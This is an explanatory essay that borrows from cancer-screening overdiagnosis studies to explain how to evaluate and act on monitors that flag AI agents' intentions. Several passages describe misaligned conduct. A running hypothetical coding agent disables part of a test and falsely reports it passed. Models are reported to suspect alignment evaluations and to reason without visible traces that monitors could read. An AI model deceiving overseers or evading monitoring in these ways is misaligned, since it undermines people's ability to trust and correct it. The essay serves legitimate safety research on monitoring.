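Epidemiologists use two methods to estimate overdiagnosis. The excess-incidence method compares the number of cancers among women with access to screening with the number among similar women without it. If follow-up lasts long enough, any cancer that would eventually have caused symptoms appears in both groups, so the extra cancers in the screened group are overdiagnosed. The lead-time method estimates how long the cancers found by screening would have taken to cause symptoms and compares that with how long the women would have lived. If a woman would have died of something else first, her cancer was overdiagnosed.

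The first method's result depends heavily on how long researchers wait. In Duffy and Parmar's simulation, which contained no harmless cancers, the first year of screening raised the number of diagnoses among women in their fifties from 4,540 to 20,756, because it brought forward cases from the next ten years. In the tenth year, diagnoses among women in their seventies dropped to 3,268, from the 5,452 expected without screening. A study that stops early, or leaves out women above the screening age, counts the early surplus but misses most of the later drop.

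A Norwegian study found 18% more cancers than expected after about ten years. At that point, Duffy and Parmar's simulation gives an excess of 25% if every woman attends screening, or 19% at the Norwegian attendance rate of 77%. Lead time alone could therefore account for the whole Norwegian excess. Estimates also depend on which cancers are in the denominator, so a British review of three randomised trials put overdiagnosis at anywhere from 10% to 20%.

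But Duffy and Parmar assumed an average lead time of 40 months, and that assumption is disputed. Vratanar and Pohar Perme developed a method, MOCCI, that estimates lead time from the excess cases. Slovenia introduced breast screening region by region between 2008 and 2019, so for several years some women were invited and others of the same age were not. MOCCI calculates the cancer rate for each age and calendar year among the uninvited women. It then takes the cancers that screening found, moves each diagnosis later by an assumed lead time, and removes those that would fall after the woman's death. Finally, it adjusts the lead times until the invited group's figures match those of the uninvited group as closely as possible.

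When Vratanar and Pohar Perme assumed that every cancer progresses, they estimated an average lead time of 3.8 years, close to Duffy and Parmar's 40 months. The model fitted significantly better when they allowed some cancers never to progress. The average lead time of the progressive cancers then fell to 1.8 years, and the remaining 30% of cancers would never have progressed. Earlier researchers who assumed that all cancers progress may therefore have mistaken some overdiagnosis for long lead times.

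MOCCI's total overdiagnosis estimate of 33% is close to the 36% that the excess-incidence method gives for the same data, partly because MOCCI fits its lead times to the excess. Although the data included 2,894 cancers found by screening, MOCCI's estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 43%. MOCCI assumes that invited and uninvited women would have had the same cancer rates without the programme, and it can reliably estimate only about two parameters.

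An earlier evaluation of the same programme shows how much estimates of overdiagnosis depend on the assumption about progression. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* (Tomšič, Zadnik and colleagues, 2025) used a model of tumour growth and estimated a median lead time of 1.23 years, almost exactly the median implied by MOCCI's estimate for progressive cancers. Yet it counted only 10 overdiagnosed cancers per 100,000 women. This figure isn't directly comparable with MOCCI's, because it is a share of all women and excludes cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But the growth model also gave every tumour a date on which it would have caused symptoms, which ruled out tumours that would never cause any. A developer would make the same mistake by assuming that every deceptive intention eventually leads to harm.

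### Infant tumours that shrink without treatment

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of young children, gave doctors a much clearer case. Most of these tumours release substances that a laboratory can measure in urine, so screening requires only a wet nappy or a strip of filter paper. Kyoto began screening infants in 1973. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that a later study found patients' survival there had risen from 17.1% to 72.2%, and that Japan extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s.

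Researchers in Quebec and Germany then compared screened children with unscreened ones. Quebec offered the test at three weeks and six months to children born between 1989 and 1994. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that doctors there diagnosed 118 cases where 54.5 were expected. Nearly all the extra cases were in babies under one, and the number of older children with the disease did not fall. *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma* (Woods, Gao and colleagues, 2002) found that deaths from neuroblastoma over nine years were no lower than in several unscreened populations.

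German researchers screened children at about one year of age, partly because the earlier tests might have come too soon. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reports that the test found 149 tumours among 1,475,773 children. Cancer that had spread occurred in 3.7 per 100,000 children in the screened group and 3.8 in the control states, and the death rates were 1.3 and 1.2 per 100,000. Schilling and colleagues estimated 7 overdiagnosed cases per 100,000 screened children, which is about 103 of the 149 tumours, or 69%. Their confidence interval corresponds to 46% to 91% of the tumours.

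Length bias was also strong. Three of the 149 children with tumours found by the test died, compared with 14 of the 55 who developed the disease after a negative test. Woods explains that the missed tumours often had unfavourable genetic markers. Some grew too fast for screening to catch, some did not release enough of the measured substances, and some resisted treatment even when they were small.

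Most children who tested positive had no tumour, so their results were false positives rather than overdiagnoses. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* reports that only 8.4% of the children with positive tests in Germany had neuroblastoma. If 69% of those children were overdiagnosed, fewer than 3% of positive tests found a tumour that would have been diagnosed without screening.

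Japan stopped screening infants for neuroblastoma in 2003. Diagnoses among infants dropped sharply and deaths did not rise, according to the National Cancer Institute. One Japanese comparison does favour screening, with 5.38 neuroblastoma deaths per 100,000 births among children born before the programme and 2.83 and 3.90 in two later groups. But treatment changed over the same years, and the controlled studies in Quebec and Germany found no reduction in deaths.

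Some Japanese doctors tested for overdiagnosis by leaving tumours in place. Yamamoto et al. (1998), in *Spontaneous Regression of Localized Neuroblastoma Detected by Mass-Screening*, watched 12 infants for between 4 and 27 months. Eleven of the tumours shrank, one of them only after growing until the child was a year old, and the twelfth grew slightly. The doctors had mostly chosen small tumours that had not spread, so the result does not apply to every case that screening found.

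*Suprarenal Masses in Very Young Infants* (Papadakis, Segura and colleagues, 2022), a later European study, followed 128 babies with a small mass near the adrenal gland. Surgeons planned to operate only if the mass grew by at least 40% or was still there after 48 weeks. Half the masses disappeared, 39 babies had surgery, and all 128 survived. A mass that disappears may have been a bleed or a cyst, so these results don't show that half the masses were overdiagnosed cancers. Of the 42 masses that tested positive on a scan for neuroblastoma, 16 (38%) disappeared.

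### Branching from a flagged state

Letting a flagged run continue is much safer in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where the agent's actions have no outside effect. The developer can also continue the same run many times, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The procedure has five steps.

1. The monitor records its flags silently while the agent works. No person or program responds to them.
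2. At the first flag in each run, the developer saves the text so far and the state of the environment, including files, databases and the clock.
3. Auditors judge whether the target state is present, without knowing how the run ended. Otherwise, a bad ending could make them more likely to find a bad intention.
4. The developer restores the saved state and lets the model continue many times, with new random choices of tokens, until the horizon chosen in advance.
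5. The developer does the same from unflagged states that match the flagged ones in task and step.

Continuing a flagged chatbot run requires, in principle, only the saved text, because the text determines the activations. Continuing an agent's run also requires restoring its environment, including its files, because a branch that starts with files left over from another branch is no longer a continuation of the same run.

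Developers need to compare flagged states with unflagged ones to judge what the flag adds. Suppose auditors confirm the state in every flagged run, and harm follows in 23% of the branches. If harm also follows in 20% of the branches from matched unflagged states, the monitor is mostly detecting difficult tasks. If it follows in only 1% of those branches, the flag is a strong warning. The expected overdiagnosis rate is 77% in both cases, so developers should report both harm probabilities along with that rate.

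Existing studies contain parts of this procedure. Merrill and Srivastava continued each run 50 times from a given sentence, but they did not use a monitor to select the sentences. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on lies they could verify, but they counted the lie itself as the outcome and did not check whether it later led to harm. *PreAct-Bench* is designed so that the unethical act follows every hidden aim. None of these studies reports the share of correctly detected states that would have stayed harmless, which would be the counterpart of the 69% in Germany.

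### How many branches it takes

If a state has probability p of leading to harm, the chance that n independent branches are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

A developer who sees no harm in 300 branches can therefore say that the probability of harm is below about 1%. With only 20 harmless branches, the developer can say only that it is below about 14%. If a state has a 2% chance of leading to harm in each branch, all 20 branches will be harmless about two times in three, since 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67.

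These limits apply to one state. To estimate the average over all flagged states, the developer has to decide whether to use many states or many branches from each. With m states and k branches from each,

variance of the estimated average = V/m + W/(m × k),

where V is the variance in harm probability between states, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which reflects the randomness of the branches. More branches reduce only the second term.

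Suppose a quarter of flagged states have an 80% chance of harm and the rest have a 4% chance, which gives an average of 23%. The table shows three ways to allocate 3,000 branches.

| Flagged states | Branches from each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 10.4 percentage points |
| 300 | 10 | 2.0 percentage points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.8 percentage points |

Running one branch from each flagged state is the same as letting each flagged run finish. A developer who only wants the overdiagnosis rate, and can collect enough flags, doesn't need to restore any states.

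Branching is useful when the developer wants to know how the states differ. In the coding-agent example, the average risk of 23% could mean that every state has a 23% chance of leading to harm, or that 23% of states always lead to harm and the rest never do. Running ten branches from each state would distinguish the two cases. In the first case, only about 7% of states would produce ten harmless branches, while in the second, 77% would.

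The same distinction matters when no harm occurs. If 300 different flagged states are each continued once and no run does harm, the average probability of harm is probably below 1%, but one flagged state in 150 could still be certain to lead to harm.

Comparing flagged and unflagged states can require far more runs. A developer needs about 2,300 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 2% and 1% at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 23% and 1%, about 30 runs in each group are enough.

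### Estimating rarer harms

Some harms are too rare to find this way but still matter to a developer whose model handles millions of requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

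They estimated these probabilities with importance sampling, which takes continuations from an altered model that does harm more often and then corrects for the alteration:

estimated probability of harm = (1/n) × Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a continuation from the altered model, hᵢ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and p and q are the probabilities of xᵢ under the original and altered models. Suppose 50 of 500 continuations are harmful, and each of those 50 is a thousand times more likely under the altered model than under the original. Each harmful continuation then has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer had sampled the original model 500 times instead, they would have had a 95% chance of finding no harm.

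Angell and colleagues made the altered models by steering. They subtracted the average activations on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones, then added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates broadly matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

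The method can fail if the altered model does harm in a different way from the original. A kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces may be missing from the sample, and the estimate will then usually be too low, with no sign of a problem. Estimation is harder for agents because the weights multiply over the whole continuation. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000, so a few continuations can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests to models that do not reason before answering, which is an easier case than a flagged agent in the middle of a task.

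Another method calculates the probability of a harmful continuation from the model's own token probabilities. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) build a tree of likely continuations from a given text. At each point they keep the most likely tokens that together cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. They stop after eight tokens, have a language model judge which continuations are harmful, and add up the probabilities of those.

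In a simplified example, suppose the coding agent has just written "The test" and each phrase counts as one token. It continues with "failed" 90% of the time, "passed" 8% of the time and something else 2% of the time. After "passed", it ends the sentence 75% of the time, admits that it disabled part of the test 20% of the time, and writes something else 5% of the time. The false report "The test passed" has a probability of 0.08 × 0.75 = 6%. The two "something else" branches, which are discarded, add up to 2.4%, so if everything after "failed" is harmless, the true probability of harm is between 6% and 8.4%.

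Kapoor and colleagues applied their tree to four open models that had refused all 100 harmful requests when always choosing the most likely token. The probability of reaching a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts with higher scores also tended to produce more harmful answers when the researchers sampled 100 full answers per prompt. But keeping only two tokens at each step can discard a lot of probability. The tree also grows quickly, since eight tokens can lead to 256 endings and 30 tokens could lead to over a billion. The method is therefore better suited to the moment just before an agent sends its report than to a flag hundreds of steps earlier.

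### When a harmless branch proves little

All these methods estimate the chance of harm only under the conditions in which the runs take place, so a harmless result may only mean that the trigger was absent. Suppose a coding agent would lie about a failing test, but the test passes in the sandbox. Every branch will be harmless, however many the developer runs, because sampling new tokens does not make the test fail. The developer should also run branches in which the test fails. If the agent then files a false report 40% of the time, and such tests fail in 5% of real runs, the chance of harm in a real run is about 2%.

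Small changes in wording can change how a model responds. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the same situation worded slightly differently.

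The follow-up may also be too short. In the study by Papadakis and colleagues, one baby's mass had disappeared from the ultrasound images at three months, but doctors found it again when the child was two, and it was a neuroblastoma. If an agent reaches a test's step limit before finishing its task, the developer should count the branch as unresolved. If 30 of 300 branches are unresolved and the other 270 are harmless, the share of the 300 that would do harm could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

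A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same share applied to 300 harmless branches, only 12 would contain no voiced suspicion. Counting only those 12 would raise the upper limit on the chance of harm from 1% to 22%.

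Those 12 may not be free of suspicion either. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

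Suspicion can also make a model look less safe, because a model that thinks the scenario is fictional might do things it would refuse to do in real use. The developer would then underestimate overdiagnosis. If the model became suspicious before the flag, branching cannot remove the suspicion, because every branch starts with the same text. Developers can reduce the problem by starting from states saved during real work and making the responses from the agent's tools realistic. For a harm such as a false report, they can also take no action on the flag in real use, let the agent finish, and check the report against the test logs before anyone receives it.

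## Set the threshold and count the alarms people will face

An overdiagnosis rate measured by branching applies only to the threshold that produced the flags. A lower threshold also picks up fainter signs of the target state, which may more often be harmless.

For men of about 60, *Empirical estimates of prostate cancer overdiagnosis by age and prostate-specific antigen* (Vickers, Sjoberg and colleagues, 2014) found a large difference between the chance that a biopsy would find prostate cancer and the chance that unscreened men with the same PSA level would be diagnosed or die in the next 25 years.

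| PSA at 60 (ng/ml) | Biopsy finds cancer | Diagnosed without screening | Dies of prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 23.2% | 19.6% | 7.2% |

At a PSA of 1, a biopsy is 29 times as likely to find cancer as the man is to die of it. At a PSA of 4, it is about three times as likely. The cancers are real in both cases. These ratios are only a rough guide to overdiagnosis, because the biopsy figures and the long-term figures come from different groups of men. They also depend on which harm is counted. At a PSA of 4, most of the cancers a biopsy can find would eventually have been diagnosed anyway, so few are overdiagnosed if the harm is symptoms rather than death.

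### What a lower threshold adds

The table below extends the example of the unattended coding agent, in which 1,000 of 100,000 runs end with a false report. All the figures are invented, and the middle row repeats those given earlier.

| Threshold | True early warnings | Overdiagnosed flags | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 700 | 500 | 25% |
| Middle | 600 | 1,980 | 2,970 | 10.8% |
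| Low | 800 | 4,000 | 14,000 | 4.3% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 200 early warnings and 13,050 other flags. Only 1.5% of the added flags come before a false report, and the developer should use that figure to decide whether the move is worthwhile. The 4.3% average includes the better flags the monitor was already raising.

AUROC can't help with this decision, since it is the same for all three rows. It can even favour the wrong probe, since it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless runs. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals so that it would do well at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. (This was an exploratory result, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection much worse.)

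A developer can instead state how much each kind of error matters. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise

(50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary requests + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55.

Under this rule, a threshold that raises the false alarm rate by one percentage point has to catch at least ten percentage points more of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. In the final tests they gave a weight of only 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, where they considered an occasional mistake acceptable. The weights reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and a developer can't set them well without knowing what responding to a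 flag achieves.

### From readings to tasks

A monitor usually reads a task many times, and one alarm may be enough to interrupt it. If each reading of a safe task has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the n readings are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reading has a 5% false alarm rate, 40.1% of safe tasks raise at least one alarm over ten readings, and 64.2% do over twenty. To keep false alarms to 5% of safe tasks with ten readings, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per reading.

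If the readings aren't independent, the rate per task can be anywhere from p to n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller), which is 5% to 50% for ten readings with p = 5%. It is 5% if the same tasks raise an alarm at every reading, and 50% if no task raises more than one. Gao points out that more data on single readings can't show where in this range a monitor falls, so the developer has to count alarms per task.

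False recalls from yearly mammograms add up almost as if each result were independent of the others. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* reports that 8.2% of annual digital mammograms led to a false recall, and that 56.3% of women screened every year for ten years could expect at least one. If the results were independent, the 8.2% rate would give 57.5% over ten years.

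Long prompts can cause the same problem within a single request. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested scored a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens. It raised false alarms on 1.1% of short coding requests but on 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, probably because a long prompt has more chances to contain a high score. The probe they selected took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and then used the highest average. It raised false alarms on 0.7% of the short requests and 1.2% of the long prompts.

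The alarm unit is whatever someone has to handle as a single case when alarms go off. If an alarm stops the whole task, the unit is the task, no matter how many readings crossed the threshold. If an engineer reviews all of one customer's alarms together at the end of the day, the unit is a customer's day. The developer should choose the unit before the test, because a threshold with an acceptable alarm rate per reading may have an unworkable rate per task.

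### How many safe tasks a threshold needs

To set a threshold for a given limit on false alarms, the developer runs the monitor on tasks known to be safe and records each task's highest score. The strictest threshold these data can support is the highest of those scores, so the monitor raises an alarm only when a task scores higher than every safe task in the sample.

Even this threshold could be too low. Suppose the budget is α, the largest share of safe tasks that may raise an alarm. The threshold breaks the budget only if all m safe tasks in the sample happened to score below the top α of safe tasks in general, and the chance of that is (1 − α)^m. If the developer wants this chance to be at most δ, then

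(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, and the result is 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 safe tasks. A 10% budget needs 29, a 1% budget needs 299 and a 0.1% budget needs 2,995. (The calculation is the same as the one for harmless branches.)

Those are the minimums for setting any threshold. With more safe tasks, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more harm. With 100 safe tasks and a 5% budget, the data support a threshold at the second-highest score with 95% confidence, not the fifth-highest. With 372 safe tasks, they support the twelfth-highest.

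The guarantee requires the safe tasks to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. The safe tasks must also come from the same distribution as the tasks in real use. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor with a certified threshold may still detect almost nothing.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied these rules to the four monitors mentioned earlier. The table gives results for the versions that combined activations with text. The figures in brackets are the false-alarm rates Gao measured on the test data.

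| Target | AUROC | Safe units for setting the threshold | Detected at 5% budget | Detected at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 69 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 372 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Planted instructions | 0.799 | 100 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Web-agent failures | 0.871 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had decided in advance that a monitor should detect at least 80% of positive cases at both budgets, and no monitor did. For high-stakes requests, this was partly because the sample was small. With only 69 safe requests, Gao had to use their highest score as the 5% threshold, which turned out to be much stricter than necessary. More safe requests would probably have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. That would not have been enough for refusals, because even a 5% threshold set without any safety margin detected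 only 75% of them.

Activations did improve detection in both settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to a text-based monitor raised detection by 26.5 percentage points for high-stakes requests and 10.6 points for refusals. At 10%, the gain was 4.1 points for refusals and 7.6 points for high-stakes requests, though the 7.6-point gain could be due to chance. The refusal result is stronger evidence despite the smaller gain, because the text monitor for refusals included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, while the one for high-stakes requests relied on simple features of the wording. Some of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but without them the gain at 5% was still 8.3 points.

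In the test with planted instructions, the agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted alarms by case rather than by attempt. One version, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts. But at the 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

The 10% budget failed in a different way, as the monitor using only activations raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases and the combined one in 20.0%. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time, so the two sets almost certainly differed. A text monitor without activations also had a 20.0% false-alarm rate and detected exactly the same cases as the combined monitor.

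Gao had wanted at least 40 positive cases and labels this test insufficiently supported. The results also depended heavily on using ten attempts per case. With one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. A developer whose agent tries each task only once can't rely on the ten-attempt figures.

For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent safe task templates, too few to set a threshold even for the 10% budget. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, so reporting a 0% false-alarm rate would be accurate but misleading.

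Gao did not choose the four settings at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often activation monitors fail. But AUROC was above 0.9 both in a setting with 72% detection and in one with no detection, which is good reason not to infer the detection rate from AUROC.

### A cheap probe and a costlier check

Developers of deployed systems reduce the burden by using a probe to select cases for a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues note that a false alarm from such a probe uses only some computation, so the developer can accept a much higher false-alarm rate. Their probes detected far more high-stakes conversations at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% than at 1%.

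Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, classifies the prompts in between. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars overlap, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed with Gemini.

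Anthropic has tested a similar system on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier checks the exchange too, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. At those rates, for every million requests, the classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500.

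Even a 0.05% refusal rate can add up when alarms are counted per user rather than per request. If every request carried the same independent risk, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. The refusals are probably concentrated among scientists, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

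A second check is most useful when its mistakes differ from the probe's. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools that look for security flaws, gives an example with 1,000 reported flaws, of which 50 are real. A first scorer passes 45 real flaws and 285 false reports, so 14% of what it passes is real. A second scorer with independent errors then passes 38 of those real flaws and about 29 of the false reports, raising the share to 57%. People have 67 reports to read instead of 330, but they miss seven more real flaws. A second scorer that made the same mistakes as the first would not remove any of the false reports. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, so a probe complements a text-based check well.

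### Why confirming the state leaves overdiagnosis

At the middle threshold, a second check that recognised the coding agent's intention perfectly would remove all 2,970 false positives but none of the 1,980 overdiagnosed flags. Similarly, an overdiagnosed tumour meets the pathological definition of cancer, as *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* points out, so a second pathologist would confirm it.

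To reduce overdiagnosis, the second check has to distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. In prostate screening, MRI now partly does this, because it detects most of the cancers that matter and misses many low-grade ones. *Ongoing and completed clinical trials on prostate cancer screening using MRI* (Wallström, Jäderling and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of men with raised PSA. In one group, doctors took samples only from areas that looked suspicious on the scan, while in the other they sampled the whole prostate whatever the scan showed. The first group had 54% fewer diagnoses of low-grade cancer in the first round of screening and, according to a later analysis, 75% fewer in subsequent rounds.

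The scan also missed some cancers that doctors would have wanted to find. In the group with full sampling, the extra samples revealed ten intermediate-grade cancers in men whose scans looked normal. Over four years, the MRI group had 16% fewer diagnoses of intermediate or high-grade cancer, a difference that chance could explain. Low grade is only a proxy for harmlessness, since doctors judge it from a tissue sample and not from how the tumour later behaves.

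The MRI scan does not make a low threshold safe either. *4Kscore as a Pre-MRI Reflex Test for Men with PSA 1.80–2.99 ng/ml* reports on men whose PSA was below the usual cut-off of 3 ng/ml. Of the 116 with a suspicious scan, 64 had no cancer in their samples, 25 had low-grade cancer and 27 had higher-grade cancer.

For the coding agent, a comparable check might be whether any test is failing when the monitor raises its flag, since an agent whose tests all pass has nothing to lie about. Suppose a test is failing at that point in 540 of the 600 runs that end in a false report, but in only 495 of the 1,980 runs where the intention doesn't lead to one. If the developer kept only the flags where the intention was confirmed and a test was failing, 52% of them would come before a false report, compared with 23% when the developer only confirms the intention. The developer would also discard 60 correct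 warnings, in runs where a test started failing later.

As the second check, the developer could also use branching: continue each confirmed run ten times in a sandbox and drop the flag if no branch does harm. This takes far less computation than branching every run, but the real run has to wait for the result. The check would remove every overdiagnosed flag if each state either always led to harm or never did. If all the states carried the same risk, it would drop only a few flags, and those runs would be no safer than the ones still flagged.

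## Test whether acting on the flag prevents harm

A flag can prevent harm only if someone responds to it. The response may fail to save a run that is heading for harm, or it may derail one that would have ended well, so installing an accurate monitor can make results worse. AUROC and positive predictive value measure how well flags predict outcomes when nobody intervenes. They can't show how often responses fail or do harm.

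### The break-even rule

Let v be the share of flagged runs that would end in harm if nobody intervened, which is the monitor's positive predictive value. Suppose the response rescues a failing run with probability r and spoils a good one with probability d. For each flag, the expected change in the number of good runs is

v × r − (1 − v) × d.

This is positive only when

v > d / (r + d).

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to all of an agent's tasks, with v as the overall failure rate. The rule works equally well for flagged runs alone, as long as v, r and d are all measured on those runs.

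If r is 0.3 and d is 0.1, the break-even point is 25%. At the middle threshold of the monitor for the unattended coding agent, 10.8% of flagged runs end in a false report, which is well below that point. Across 5,550 flagged runs, the response would prevent 180 false reports and spoil 495 good runs, so the developer gains only if one false report does more damage than 2.75 spoiled runs.

Overdiagnosed flags alone are enough to cause a net loss here. Even if a perfect second check removed all 2,970 false positives, the response would prevent 180 false reports but spoil 198 good runs in which the monitor had correctly flagged the agent's intention.

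The rule also helps with choosing a threshold. At the high threshold, exactly 25% of flagged runs end in a false report, so the response prevents 120 and spoils 120. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one prevents another 60 false reports but spoils another 1,305 runs, or about 22 for each report. (This assumes that r and d stay the same at every threshold, which a developer would have to check.)

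### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's text after each step and predicts whether the task will fail. The critic doesn't use activations, but the break-even rule applies whatever the monitor reads. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks absent from its training data.

When the critic's estimated chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, for four versions in total. The table gives the agents' success rates on questions that require several documents (HotPotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated household chores (ALFWorld).

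| Test | Agent's model | No intervention | Four versions of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
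| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

No version of the critic improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost 25 to 30 percentage points on HotPotQA and even more on GAIA, though GAIA had only 30 tasks. The critic helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, so there are few successes to disrupt. The largest gain there, 2.8 points, is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.014), but it is the best of twelve results, so it is weak evidence.

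A better critic would not have changed much. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but random. Even knowing exactly which runs would fail would have gained only 4 to 8 points. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, in runs where it would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Undoing one action could make the agent abandon a correct answer and start a needless search.

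Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment to estimate r, d and the failure rate. Their own pilot on ALFWorld gave an r of 12% and a d of 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, just above that rate, so the pilot correctly predicted a small gain. But the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each round, so the estimate of d is based on very few runs.

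Chance also inflates both rates when researchers compare one run with the critic to one run without it. If an agent had a 57% chance of success on every task and the developer ran it twice, 43% of the first round's successes would fail in the second round without any intervention. The net change in success is still a fair estimate. To measure r and d, the developer can restore each flagged state and continue from it many times with the response and many times without.

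### The same alarms with a different response

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show how much the outcome depends on what is done after a flag. Their monitor, also a small language model that reads text, stops coding agents that seem likely to fail. The agent then starts again, either from scratch or with access to the code edits from the stopped attempt, which it can inspect, use or ignore. It doesn't receive its earlier reasoning, because the researchers had noticed that summaries of a failed attempt tended to make the agent repeat its mistakes.

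At its loosest setting, the monitor stopped about 194 of 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. About 114 of these would have failed and about 80 would have succeeded. These counts are calculated from the study's rates.

| | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Good runs spoiled | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Break-even point | 58% | 23% |
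| Flagged runs that would have failed | 59% | 59% |
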